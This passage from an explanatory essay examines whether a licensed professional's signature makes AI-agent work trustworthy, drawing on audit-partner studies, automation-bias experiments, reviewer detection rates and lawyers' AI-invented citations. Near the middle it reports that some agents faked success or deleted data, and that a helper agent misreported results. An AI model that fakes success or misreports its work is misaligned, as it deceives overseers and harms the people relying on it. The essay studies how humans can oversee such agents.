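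But a regulator may be slow to use that power. If a rural clinic depends on the system because it has no physician, withdrawing approval could leave its patients without care. Supporters of licensing would need to plan for this before approval, perhaps by keeping a telehealth doctor available.

Nobody has vouched for the system as a Qualified Person vouches for a batch of medicine. The directors of the two state bodies and Doctronic's chief executive signed the agreement, but under its terms it is not an endorsement or approval of the technology, and Doctronic must hold both state bodies harmless from claims arising from its work. The signatures authorise an experiment but do not certify that the evidence is good enough to stop checking individual prescriptions.

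Utah could close this gap by having a named, qualified person sign a statement, when a pilot moves to less review, that the results justify the change for a stated version and scope. The signer would risk their standing if they had not examined the evidence. They would study one body of evidence instead of approving thousands of prescriptions.

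## Does a licence at risk make signers check?

The four views disagree first about how personal exposure affects a signer. Supporters of responsible charge and of reliance both assume that someone who could lose a licence will do the work the signature implies. Critics of rubber-stamping expect many signers to sign without doing that work, and supporters of system approval doubt that the check is worth doing once an agent is good enough. A simple model of the signer's choice helps show when each expectation is reasonable.

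### When checking pays

Suppose a signer puts a money value on everything at risk, including the licence. Checking a piece of work then pays for the signer if

e × d × q × L > c,

where e is the chance that the work contains a serious error, d is the signer's detection rate, q is the chance that someone later traces a missed error to the signer, L is what the signer then loses, and c is the cost of checking. The left side is the loss that the signer can expect to avoid by checking.

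Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets 5 per cent of its work wrong, the signer would find 80 per cent of the errors by checking, and people trace 10 per cent of missed errors to the signer, who loses $500,000 each time. Checking a piece of work is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.1 × $500,000 = $2,000 to the signer. If it costs $1,500, the signer checks, and 1 per cent of the released work is still wrong.

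If the vendor improves the agent until only 1 per cent of its work is wrong, checking is worth just $400 to the signer, who stops checking. The share of released work that is wrong is then 1 per cent, the same as before. Checking would be worthwhile again only if q rose above 37.5 per cent or L rose above $1,875,000.

An agent that improves by less can leave clients worse off, as the table shows.

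| Agent's error rate | Value of checking to the signer | Does the signer check? | Released work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | $2,000 | Yes | 1 per cent |
| 4 per cent | $1,600 | Yes | 0.8 per cent |
| 3 per cent | $1,200 | No | 3 per cent |
| 1 per cent | $400 | No | 1 per cent |

The signer stops checking when the agent's error rate falls below 3.75 per cent. Clients who had been receiving work with an error rate below 1 per cent then receive work with several times as many errors, even though the agent has improved and the signature is the same.

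Signers are sometimes right to stop checking. With a 1 per cent error rate, the check prevents an error in 0.8 per cent of items, so it is worth $1,500 only if an error does more than $187,500 of harm. Most clients with a simple tax return would be better off with a lower fee and no check, while the owner of a building would want the check. But the signer's choice depends on L, and a licensing board may impose much the same penalty in both cases.

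### Limits of the threat

The signer can also choose a cheaper check. Suppose a $150 skim finds half of the errors. When the agent gets 5 per cent of the work wrong, the skim avoids an expected loss of $1,250 and leaves the signer $1,100 better off, while the full check leaves the signer only $500 better off. A signer who compared the two would skim, and 2.5 per cent of the released work would be wrong.

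A signer can lose a licence only once, which weakens the threat for anyone who signs a lot. Suppose an accountant signs off 2,000 items a season from an agent with a 1 per cent error rate, and loses a licence worth $500,000 if anyone traces even one error. The chance of losing it is 86 per cent if the accountant checks nothing and 33 per cent if the accountant checks everything. Checking everything therefore avoids an expected loss of about $268,000 over the season, or $134 an item. It would avoid $400 an item if the accountant could lose the licence again for each traced error.

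Insurance has a similar effect. A policy that pays the client also reduces the signer's own loss. If the insurer would cover $300,000 of the $500,000, a check on the agent with the 5 per cent error rate is worth only $800 to the signer. Insurers can offset this by charging careless signers more, if they can identify them.

The signer also has to guess e. A signer who carefully checks 200 items from an agent with a 1 per cent error rate, and catches 80 per cent of errors on average, has a 20 per cent chance of finding none. That signer could easily conclude that the work had no errors.

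Many professionals check what they sign because of pride or duty, without weighing the risk to their licence. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, once hoped to draw on those motives. Its attempt led to some of the best evidence on whether a personal signature changes how carefully people work.

### Audit partners and their names

In the US, the partner who leads an audit, called the engagement partner, signs the report in the firm's name. In 2009 the PCAOB suggested that partners sign their own names too, partly because "the act of signing itself" might strengthen their sense of accountability. Audit firms objected that partners already answered to their firm, the regulator and the courts, and that a personal signature would increase legal risk and make audits more expensive. In the model's terms, the PCAOB wanted to raise q and L, and the firms thought both were already high.

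The UK had just adopted such a rule, for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared UK companies before and after the rule, and with matched companies in the US and other European countries. One of their measures was abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of profit that comes from accounting estimates and timing instead of cash. Researchers treat unusually large ones as a sign that managers may have manipulated the figures and the auditor let them.

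In the first year of the UK rule, abnormal accruals fell, and companies became less likely to meet an earnings threshold, which managers sometimes do by adjusting the accounts. Auditors issued more qualified reports, which express reservations about the accounts. Audit fees also rose, which may mean that partners did more work, though they may also have charged for the extra risk. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, found that UK analysts had better information after the rule, partly because audits improved.

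The Dutch evidence is less encouraging. The Netherlands had no tradition of partner signatures before the European Union required them. In *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate* (2014), Blay, Notbohm and colleagues used several measures to compare Dutch audits from before and after the change with each other and with UK audits. They detected no substantial change in quality.

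After years of argument, the PCAOB settled on a compromise. Since 31 January 2017, firms have had to name the partner on Form AP, a separate filing due within 35 days after the audit report first appears in a securities filing. The partner still signs the audit report only in the firm's name. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees were significantly higher, and audits quicker, in the first year.

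Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, examined the same year and reached a different conclusion, though Chan Li had also co-written the positive UK study. They first compared 2,203 to 3,226 US companies, depending on the measure, with the same companies a year earlier and, like Burke and colleagues, found smaller abnormal accruals and higher fees.

They then asked whether the change was any larger than among companies that the new rule should not have affected. They used two main comparison groups:

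- companies that had already named the partner at their annual shareholders' meeting and published the record online;
- companies whose auditors had signed their reports in the months just before the rule took effect.

Compared with these groups, eight of the nine measures of audit quality showed no statistically significant improvement. The ninth did improve, as companies recognised bad news in their earnings faster relative to good news. Fees rose by about 4 per cent compared with companies that had already named the partner, but not compared with the other group. A further comparison with UK companies, whose partners had been signing since 2009, showed no effect on quality or fees.

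A null result can mean that a study was too small to detect an effect, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated the range of effects that their data could not rule out. For abnormal accruals, that range was from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014, whereas Carcello and Li had estimated a fall of 0.041 in the UK. Form AP may therefore have had a small effect, but probably not one as large as the UK signature appeared to have.

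There were hints of improvement where the model would predict it. Abnormal accruals fell more at companies with weak internal controls, where e is high, and at companies with a high risk of lawsuits, where q is high. But the pattern did not hold across all measures of quality, and the researchers tested many characteristics, so a few positive results could be due to chance.

More recent US evidence suggests that naming partners made them more cautious but not more accurate. An audit report should carry a going-concern warning when the auditor doubts that the company can survive. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) finds that both these warnings and the rate of false alarms increased after Form AP. A partner has much more to fear from failing to warn about a company that collapses than from warning about one that survives, so personal exposure gives the partner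 a reason to warn too often. An accountant reviewing agent-produced returns could likewise send back more good ones.

However, the increase may be due to a new accounting standard on how managers disclose doubts about a company's survival, which came into force at about the same time. Cunningham and colleagues left going-concern warnings out of their tests because of this overlap.

### Why the audit results disagree

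Much of the disagreement between the two US studies of Form AP comes from their comparison groups. If audits improved everywhere in 2017, a simple comparison with the previous year would make the whole improvement look like an effect of Form AP. The UK study used foreign companies for comparison, but the UK rule took effect during the financial crisis, which gave auditors other reasons to be careful and may not have affected every country equally.

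Audit partners' existing exposure also differed between the countries. US partners already faced PCAOB inspections, personal sanctions and investors' lawsuits, whereas the UK did not allow class actions against companies and their auditors. A signature could therefore increase a partner's exposure more in Britain. This doesn't explain the Dutch result, since the Dutch study treated the UK as having a similar legal and accounting environment to the Netherlands.

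The rules also differed. A British partner personally signs the report that investors read, while an American partner's name goes on a form that few investors may look up. Cunningham and colleagues cite early research that found no significant trading when companies' forms appeared, even when the partner had changed. They also cite an experiment in which people were less willing to invest in a company if its audit partner was linked to another client that had corrected its accounts. A partner's name can affect investors' decisions, but only if they see it and know the partner's history.

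The partner's firm may also soften the consequences of poor work. *Compliance Week's All Form AP articles* describes research suggesting that audit firms may shield low-performing partners from clients by saying little about inspection results. If so, naming the partner raises q but does not raise L much.

Finally, nobody can observe audit quality directly. The clearest evidence of a bad audit is a company's later correction of its accounts, but in the US sample the announcement came an average of 786 days after the misstated period began. Cunningham and colleagues instead used estimates of how likely a misstatement was. A partner who checked more carefully in 2017 could have caught errors that would not have shown up in any of these measures.

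Some theorists expect mixed results even from perfect data. In *What's in a Name? Reputation and Monitoring in the Audit Market*, naming the audit partner gives that partner more reason to protect a personal reputation. The other partners no longer share that reputation, so they have less reason to monitor the audit, and the net effect on quality is uncertain. Higher fees, outside monitoring or different incentives inside the firm could offset the weaker monitoring. *Audit partner identification and audit quality* (Lee and Levine, 2020) likewise models the firm's internal quality control as a choice made alongside the partner's own.

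The same could happen in a tax firm. Once one accountant signs every return, the other partners may feel less need to spend money testing the agent, although they know far more about its overall record than a client does.

### Accountability when a machine gives advice

Laboratory experiments come closer to the task of signing off an agent's work. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students fly simulated flights in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into a danger zone. Half had a computer aid that prompted them, and they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

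The aid gave no prompt on six events, and students using it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six, the aid's recommendation contradicted the other instruments, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it.

These students underrated the machine, estimating that it gave correct directions 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. Checking was also easy, because the gauges were on the same screen. Their mistakes are therefore hard to explain with the model, and look more like lapses of attention than decisions that checking was not worth it. A larger L would help such people only if it made them more attentive.

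In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested accountability as a remedy for automation bias in two groups of participants. In a follow-up study using a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer errors from automation bias when they had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

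Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put pilots of highly automated aircraft through simulated flights with similar opportunities for error. Holding some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. When the researchers looked back at the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may simply feel more responsible.

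A plausible reason for the difference is that pilots have licences and careers at risk even before a researcher asks them to justify themselves, whereas students in a laboratory have almost nothing at stake. US audit partners are in the same position as the pilots. If extra accountability matters most to people who have little of it, harsher penalties for licensed signers may achieve less than the student experiments suggest.

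The machine's reliability also seems to matter. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the worse aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared when students were held accountable. A signer checking an agent with a 1 per cent error rate sees far fewer mistakes to remind them to check than someone using an aid that is wrong four times in ten.

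In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, by León, Chiou and Wilkins, 40 people managed resources with an AI agent that acted as a partner instead of an adviser. Half of them expected to have to justify their strategy, and that half shared more. This shows that accountability can change how people work with an AI agent, though sharing resources is a very different task from finding the agent's mistakes.

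Wilkins, who has studied accountability and automation at Arizona State University, notes that much of the research on accountability has looked at how people deal with one another, and surprisingly little of it at how accountability works alongside modern technology. The laboratory experiments also differ from licensed signing in how likely and how large the loss is. A student who expects to explain a decision to a researcher in the next room faces a q close to 100 per cent and a very small L. A licensed signer usually faces a large loss that is unlikely and perhaps years away. The experiments therefore support making signers explain their work soon after they sign it, but provide much less evidence about the threat of losing a licence.

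### Does signing make people honest?

A signature might also work by reminding people to be truthful, whatever the penalty. The best-known evidence for this came from Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012), who reported three experiments on where the signature should go on a form.

In the first study, 101 students reported their earnings from a task on a mock tax form and could cheat for money. Some signed a declaration that they had "carefully examined this return" before filling it in, some signed it afterwards, and some saw no declaration. Those who signed first reportedly cheated much less than those who signed last. A second laboratory study, with 60 students, had a similar result. In the third, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings, and those who signed at the top appeared to report driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom.

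The finding spread quickly, and governments tried putting the signature first on their own forms. Then *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six new studies with 5,794 people and found no effect. The team included all five original researchers. One of the six studies repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 participants instead of 101. Signing first made no detectable difference to the share of people who cheated, how much they overclaimed or the expenses they reported.

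They also published the insurance data, in which the two groups' odometer readings had differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed, although random assignment should have made them nearly equal. Researchers who run the blog Data Colada then showed that the insurance data were fabricated. One of the original researchers said he was "completely convinced" by their analysis, The Volokh Conspiracy reported. The journal retracted the paper on 13 September 2021, according to Mazar (2023) in *Living #100*. Data Colada's later post *Clusterfake* examined the first laboratory study, and Behavioral Scientist's *Harvard Professor Under Scrutiny for Alleged Data Fraud* describes the problem there as alleged fraud.

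The failed replications provide little evidence on whether signing is better than not signing, because they mostly compared two signature positions on the form. One of the six new studies included people who signed nothing, and it found no difference, but Kristal and colleagues considered the evidence too thin for a conclusion. They list two field trials that added a signature prompt at the start of a form. In one, US vendors declared more sales. In the other, taxpayers in Guatemala, who also had to sign at the end, did not change what they reported.

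Even a reliable effect on honesty would help with only part of a signer's job. The students knew how many problems they had solved and could choose whether to lie about it. An accountant who signs a tax return prepared by an agent may sincerely believe it is correct when it isn't. Honesty matters more if the signature also declares what the signer did, such as tracing every income figure to a source document, because the signer knows whether they did it.

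### From audits to agents

The audit studies measure what happens when a professional who already answers to a firm and a regulator becomes easier for outsiders to identify. None of them compares signed and unsigned work by the same people. Adding a licensed signer would be a larger change for a firm whose agents release work with no responsible person, so the US results do not rule out a larger effect there. The US results are a closer guide for a CPA who already signs tax returns, and they suggest that drawing more attention to the accountant's name would change little.

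Agents also deliver far more items for signature than an audit partner ever signs. A signer can lose a licence only once, so with more items to sign, the threat of losing it gives them less reason to check each item.

The UK fee increase is probably relevant to both. If signers respond to exposure by doing more work, someone has to pay for it, and firms that bought an agent to reduce review time may discourage it. The employer then effectively sets c, because an accountant who falls behind may lose a bonus or a job.

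In the model, a higher q (the chance of tracing an error) can substitute for a higher L, but q is easier to raise in practice. Few individuals could pay $1,875,000, and a board can't take away more than the whole licence. The chance of tracing an error can rise much further, and it already varies between professions. A lawyer's opponent in court has a strong reason to look up the lawyer's citations, which is partly why judges have been able to sanction lawyers who signed filings containing material made up by AI. By contrast, a design flaw in a building may stay hidden for decades.

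Regulators could raise q by inspecting signed work at random. If inspectors always find the error in an item they examine, and people still trace 10 per cent of the errors in the rest, inspectors would have to examine about 31 per cent of items to raise q above 37.5 per cent. If each inspection costs as much as the signer's check, that adds about $460 an item, for a total of about $1,960. The arrangement prevents an error in 0.8 per cent of items, so it is worth paying for only where an error does more than about $245,000 of harm.

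## Can a careful signer find the errors in agent work?

A signer who checks the work may still miss errors, and each of the four views depends on how many they miss. If a final check misses more errors, there is a stronger case for having the signer direct the work or for dropping the signature. The signer also needs a larger sample before relying on a tested system.

Suppose an agent gets 90 per cent of its work right, and a reviewer approves 95 per cent of the correct work and 40 per cent of the wrong work. Out of 1,000 items, the reviewer approves 855 correct ones and 40 wrong ones, so 95.5 per cent of approved work is right. If the reviewer instead approves 90 per cent of the wrong work, 90 wrong items get through and the figure falls to 90.5 per cent. The signature then adds almost no information, because the client could already expect 90 per cent. This second reviewer still rejects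 55 items, 45 of them correct, so a count of rejections could make the review look thorough.

### How many errors reviewers find

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before participants could hand it over, but the researchers warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. Two of each person's six tasks contained a planted defect that the checks did not catch. In one of these tasks, the code was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

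Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome (39 per cent). They did more than the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases. But in 23 cases they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code. In 40 cases they tested something the task required, and in 35 of those the test exposed the defect. Participants overlooked the evidence in five of the 35 cases and failed to fix the defect in four more.

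Participants' confidence did not reliably show whether their code was correct. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the cases where they handed over defective code. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference. These were exercises with no client, and one participant said they would have checked more on a serious task.

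*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that browses the web to answer questions. In the final experiment, 12 employees of a large technology company judged eight finished answers, four of them wrong. They had about five minutes for each answer and could use a browser freely. They saw the agent's ordinary log for half of the answers and a redesigned display for the rest. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54 per cent) with the log and the same number with the redesigned display. They also rejected two of 24 correct answers when using the log.

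The table applies these results to an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time. Dissanayake's team did not report how often participants broke correct code, so that row uses the 95 per cent from the example.

| Reviewer | Correct work approved | Wrong work approved | Approved work that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer in the example | 95 per cent | 40 per cent | 95.5 per cent |
| Lax reviewer in the example | 95 per cent | 90 per cent | 90.5 per cent |
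| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | 95 per cent (assumed) | 61 per cent | 93.4 per cent |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, ordinary log | 92 per cent | 46 per cent | 94.7 per cent |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, redesigned display | 100 per cent | 46 per cent | 95.2 per cent |

The people who judged the browsing agent came close to the careful reviewer, while the programmers fell roughly midway between the careful and lax reviewers. Their checks would remove between about two-fifths and just over half of the errors. That helps, but it may not be enough. In the earlier example of clients who check less because they see a signature, the signer had to find a third of the errors just to leave the clients no worse off, and the programmers found only 28 per cent in the first of their two rounds.

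A low detection rate also gives the signer less reason to check. In the model of the signer's choice, a signer who found 80 per cent of errors gained $2,000 by checking an item from an agent with a 5 per cent error rate. At a detection rate of 39 per cent, the gain is about $990, so a signer whose check costs $1,500 would stop checking.

A signer's detection rate varies with the task, though. In the coding study, participants fixed 75 per cent of the defects in one task and 8 per cent in another. An agent that tests its own work will remove the errors that tests can catch, so the errors that reach the signer will tend to be harder to find. The signer's detection rate could therefore fall as the agent improves.

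### Physicians shown wrong advice

Physicians resemble licensed signers more closely than programmers in a laboratory do. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendation on each. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

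Those physicians scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group with unaltered advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the other group. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the physicians were right about 62 per cent of the time on those three. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

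The trial shows that wrong advice can mislead trained professionals even when using it is optional. It doesn't measure sign-off directly, because the physicians had to make their own diagnosis, whereas a signer receives a finished one.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, an AI system that searches medical literature and cites its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

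Physicians kept the right answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they were right at first and CORA was wrong. They kept it in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where they saw no supporting citation. The citations may not explain the whole gap, because they were not assigned at random and a physician who already found CORA convincing may have read its sources more generously.

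These physicians had worked out the right answer before seeing the machine's, yet they abandoned it about a third of the time. An accountant who opens a finished tax return hasn't worked out their own answer first.

Researchers documented automation bias long before language models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. As with the programmers, experience reduced the problem but did not remove it.

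In all of these experiments the machine was wrong far more often than a good agent would be, and people may grow less alert when errors are rarer. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the automatic checks had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so a larger study is needed to confirm it.

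### Why agent work is hard to check

A clumsy draft from a junior colleague often prompts the reader to look closely, but an agent can present wrong work as neatly as right work. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language makes people trust output more than they should, but the review found no study that tested this directly. Similarly, some people who judged the browsing agent said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. The steps could be reasonable in outline even if the agent carried one of them out badly.

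Omissions are even harder to find. In an earlier experiment by the same team, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs it could not find the youth price and estimated it, and participants noticed in only three of those runs. Another task was to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and the agent often failed to scroll down to the section that held them. In the final experiment, one participant had no way to check whether the agent's search was complete and complained, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

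Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets 99 per cent of its steps right and its mistakes are independent, it makes at least one mistake in about 40 per cent of 50-step tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes in 2,518 agent runs, nearly three a run. After their first mistake, the agents often failed to recover and rarely caught the error themselves. In some runs that ended with a passing result, the agents had deleted data or faked their success.

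*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise agents while they run. This is close to the engineers' rule of responsible charge, and it likewise takes up the supervisor's time.

A signer in a hurry may read the agent's own summary instead. One participant ordering a pizza through the browsing agent read in its log that three items were in the cart and believed it, but the cart held two. The redesigned display had a similar weakness. It listed the task's requirements and put a green tick beside each one recorded as met in the agent's log, whether or not the agent had met it. When participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with this display and 3.6 with the ordinary log. A CPA who looks only at the items that TaxGPT's second agent has flagged depends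 on that agent in the same way.

### Reviewers who had already done the work

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had unusually well-informed reviewers grade papers written by AI agents. They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors to write its own paper. The agents did all the engineering, including literature searches and hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

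The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. One agent had tried a few ways of detecting a change in data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such method could exist, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". The reviewers had spent months on the same questions and recognised the agents' opening ideas as similar to their own early ones, so they were well placed to see that the agents had dropped those ideas after weak tests.

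AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts but mixed the serious ones in with minor complaints. The experts mainly added a sense of which faults were fatal. The agents' own reviews mostly returned a "Weak Reject", a milder verdict than the experts', and one outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. No human expert without that background graded the same papers, so we can't tell how much the background helped. A repeat of one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar faults, and the team plans to test newer models.

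Even if doing the work first makes someone a better reviewer, few firms could have reviewers do that for every item. The experts spent days grading, on top of the months they had spent on the question, and someone who has already solved a problem has little use for an agent's solution. Ordinary expert review takes less time but is less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues recount that NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same submissions, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

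A firm could still use the idea on a sample. An accountant might prepare ten returns from scratch and record the results before opening the agent's versions. The accountant would have to investigate every difference, because Chanda's physicians show how easily people give up a correct answer.

### Cheap and costly checks

Some claims take far less effort to check than to produce. A lawyer can look up a quotation in a minute or two, even if the agent took much longer to find it. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language so that a small program checks every step, and the reader then only has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted.

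A signer cannot check a judgment about a building site from the agent's records alone. Suppose an agent reads the results of four boreholes and concludes that the soil under a planned foundation is uniform. The signer can confirm that the agent copied the results correctly, but the conclusion also depends on the soil between the boreholes. To check that, the signer has to visit the site, order more drilling or draw on experience of similar ground.

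| Claim in the agent's work | How a signer can check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation from a court ruling | Look it up | Whether the ruling supports the argument |
| A total on a tax return | Recompute it from the source documents | Whether the client supplied every document |
| A machine-checked proof | Run the checker and read the theorem | Whether the theorem answers the client's question |
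| A program that passes its tests | Run it on new cases chosen from the requirements | Cases that nobody thought of |
| A research conclusion | Study the methods, and perhaps repeat the experiments | Better approaches that the agent never tried |
| A judgment of site conditions | Visit the site or gather new data | What the ground holds where nobody has looked |

The checks towards the bottom of the table take more work, and people may skip them more often. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that the harder an AI's output is to verify, the more likely people are to defer to it.

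Most professional documents mix the two kinds. A structural report might contain 200 figures that software can recompute, all of which depend on one assumption about the soil. A signer who gave every item equal time would spend almost all of that time on the figures. It would make more sense to have software check the figures and the signer examine the assumption. The research agents offer some support for this division of labour. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misreported a result, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check the helpers, caught all five.

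An easy check can also mislead a signer who expects too much of it. In the dermatology study, CORA was right on 92.9 per cent of questions when most of the physicians rating its sources judged that at least one supported its answer, and on 65.8 per cent when they did not. Checking the sources therefore helped identify which answers were more likely to be right, but about one in 14 supported answers was still wrong.

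### What helps reviewers

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians, provides the best evidence for a reviewer aid. As in the Pakistani trial, the physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

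The score measures the quality of the physicians' reasoning, so the trial doesn't show how many more errors they caught or which part of the aid helped. The trial may also make the traffic light look more effective than it is, because the errors were planted. Other models have no particular reason to repeat a mistake that a researcher invented, but they may share the mistakes that a model makes on its own.

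Telling reviewers what they missed may also help. After the programmers saw how their first three solutions had performed, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 per cent to 51 per cent in the second round. They ran extra checks about as often as before, but chose them better and understood the results more often. Every programmer received this feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Some participants also said that learning of a failure had made them suspect a trap, and that suspicion could fade in ordinary work unless a firm kept testing its signers.

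The kind of check matters more than the number of checks. Programmers fixed the code in 26 of the 40 cases where they tested something the task required, but in at most two of the 23 cases where they used only generic checks. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program ignored capital letters, tested that, and found the defect. A signer could do the same by listing what the client asked for before opening the agent's work, then testing the requirements that the agent's own examples leave out.

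Better displays have helped less. With the redesigned display, people who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but people did not spot more errors. In the team's earlier comparison of three summary formats, people recognised 65 per cent of wrong answers with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, and 39 per cent with a flowchart of the agent's steps. They judged different tasks with each format, so the tasks may explain part of the gap.

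*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that compared using AI for a first opinion with using it for a second. Both worked better than conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI working alone.

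Firms can also choose an agent whose work is easier to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. The second would therefore take about a quarter less of signers' time, a difference that a firm comparing accuracy alone would miss.

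## Lawyers who signed filings containing AI inventions

US litigation is the closest real test of whether a licensed signature makes AI-written work credible. A lawyer must sign every brief filed for a client in federal court, and anyone with a legal database can look up a citation in a minute or two. The other side has a strong reason to do so, and judges publish their sanctions. If the risk to their licence makes lawyers check anything, it should be whether the cases they cite exist.

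### What the signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers papers filed in federal trial courts. A lawyer must sign each paper, and people who represent themselves must sign their own. The signer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe that:

- existing law supports the legal arguments, or there is a serious argument for changing it;
- the factual claims have evidence behind them, or are likely to have it after further investigation;
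- the paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment.

A lawyer who researches a question properly and loses has not broken the rule, because a signature is not a promise to be right. But a made-up case isn't existing law, and a lawyer who never looked it up has not made a reasonable inquiry.

Appeals courts have their own rules, which judges read similarly. In its order in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, wrote that a lawyer breaks the rules "at the point of signing and filing", not while researching or drafting. It makes no difference whether the lawyer, an assistant or an AI system wrote the brief. By signing, the lawyer attests to having reviewed it and takes responsibility for its accuracy, which means personally reading every authority it cites.

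Courts require the lawyer to read every citation, which differs from both of the main models for signing off agent-produced work. Under responsible charge, engineering boards ask whether the engineer directed the work. Under the other model, the signer can rely on a tested system and read only a sample of its output. The stricter duty is practical for lawyers because a brief has few enough citations for one person to read them all.

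### Counting the cases

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, began listing court decisions about invented material in April 2025 to find out how big the problem was. The inventions, usually called hallucinations, include cases that don't exist, false quotations and real cases cited for points they don't support.

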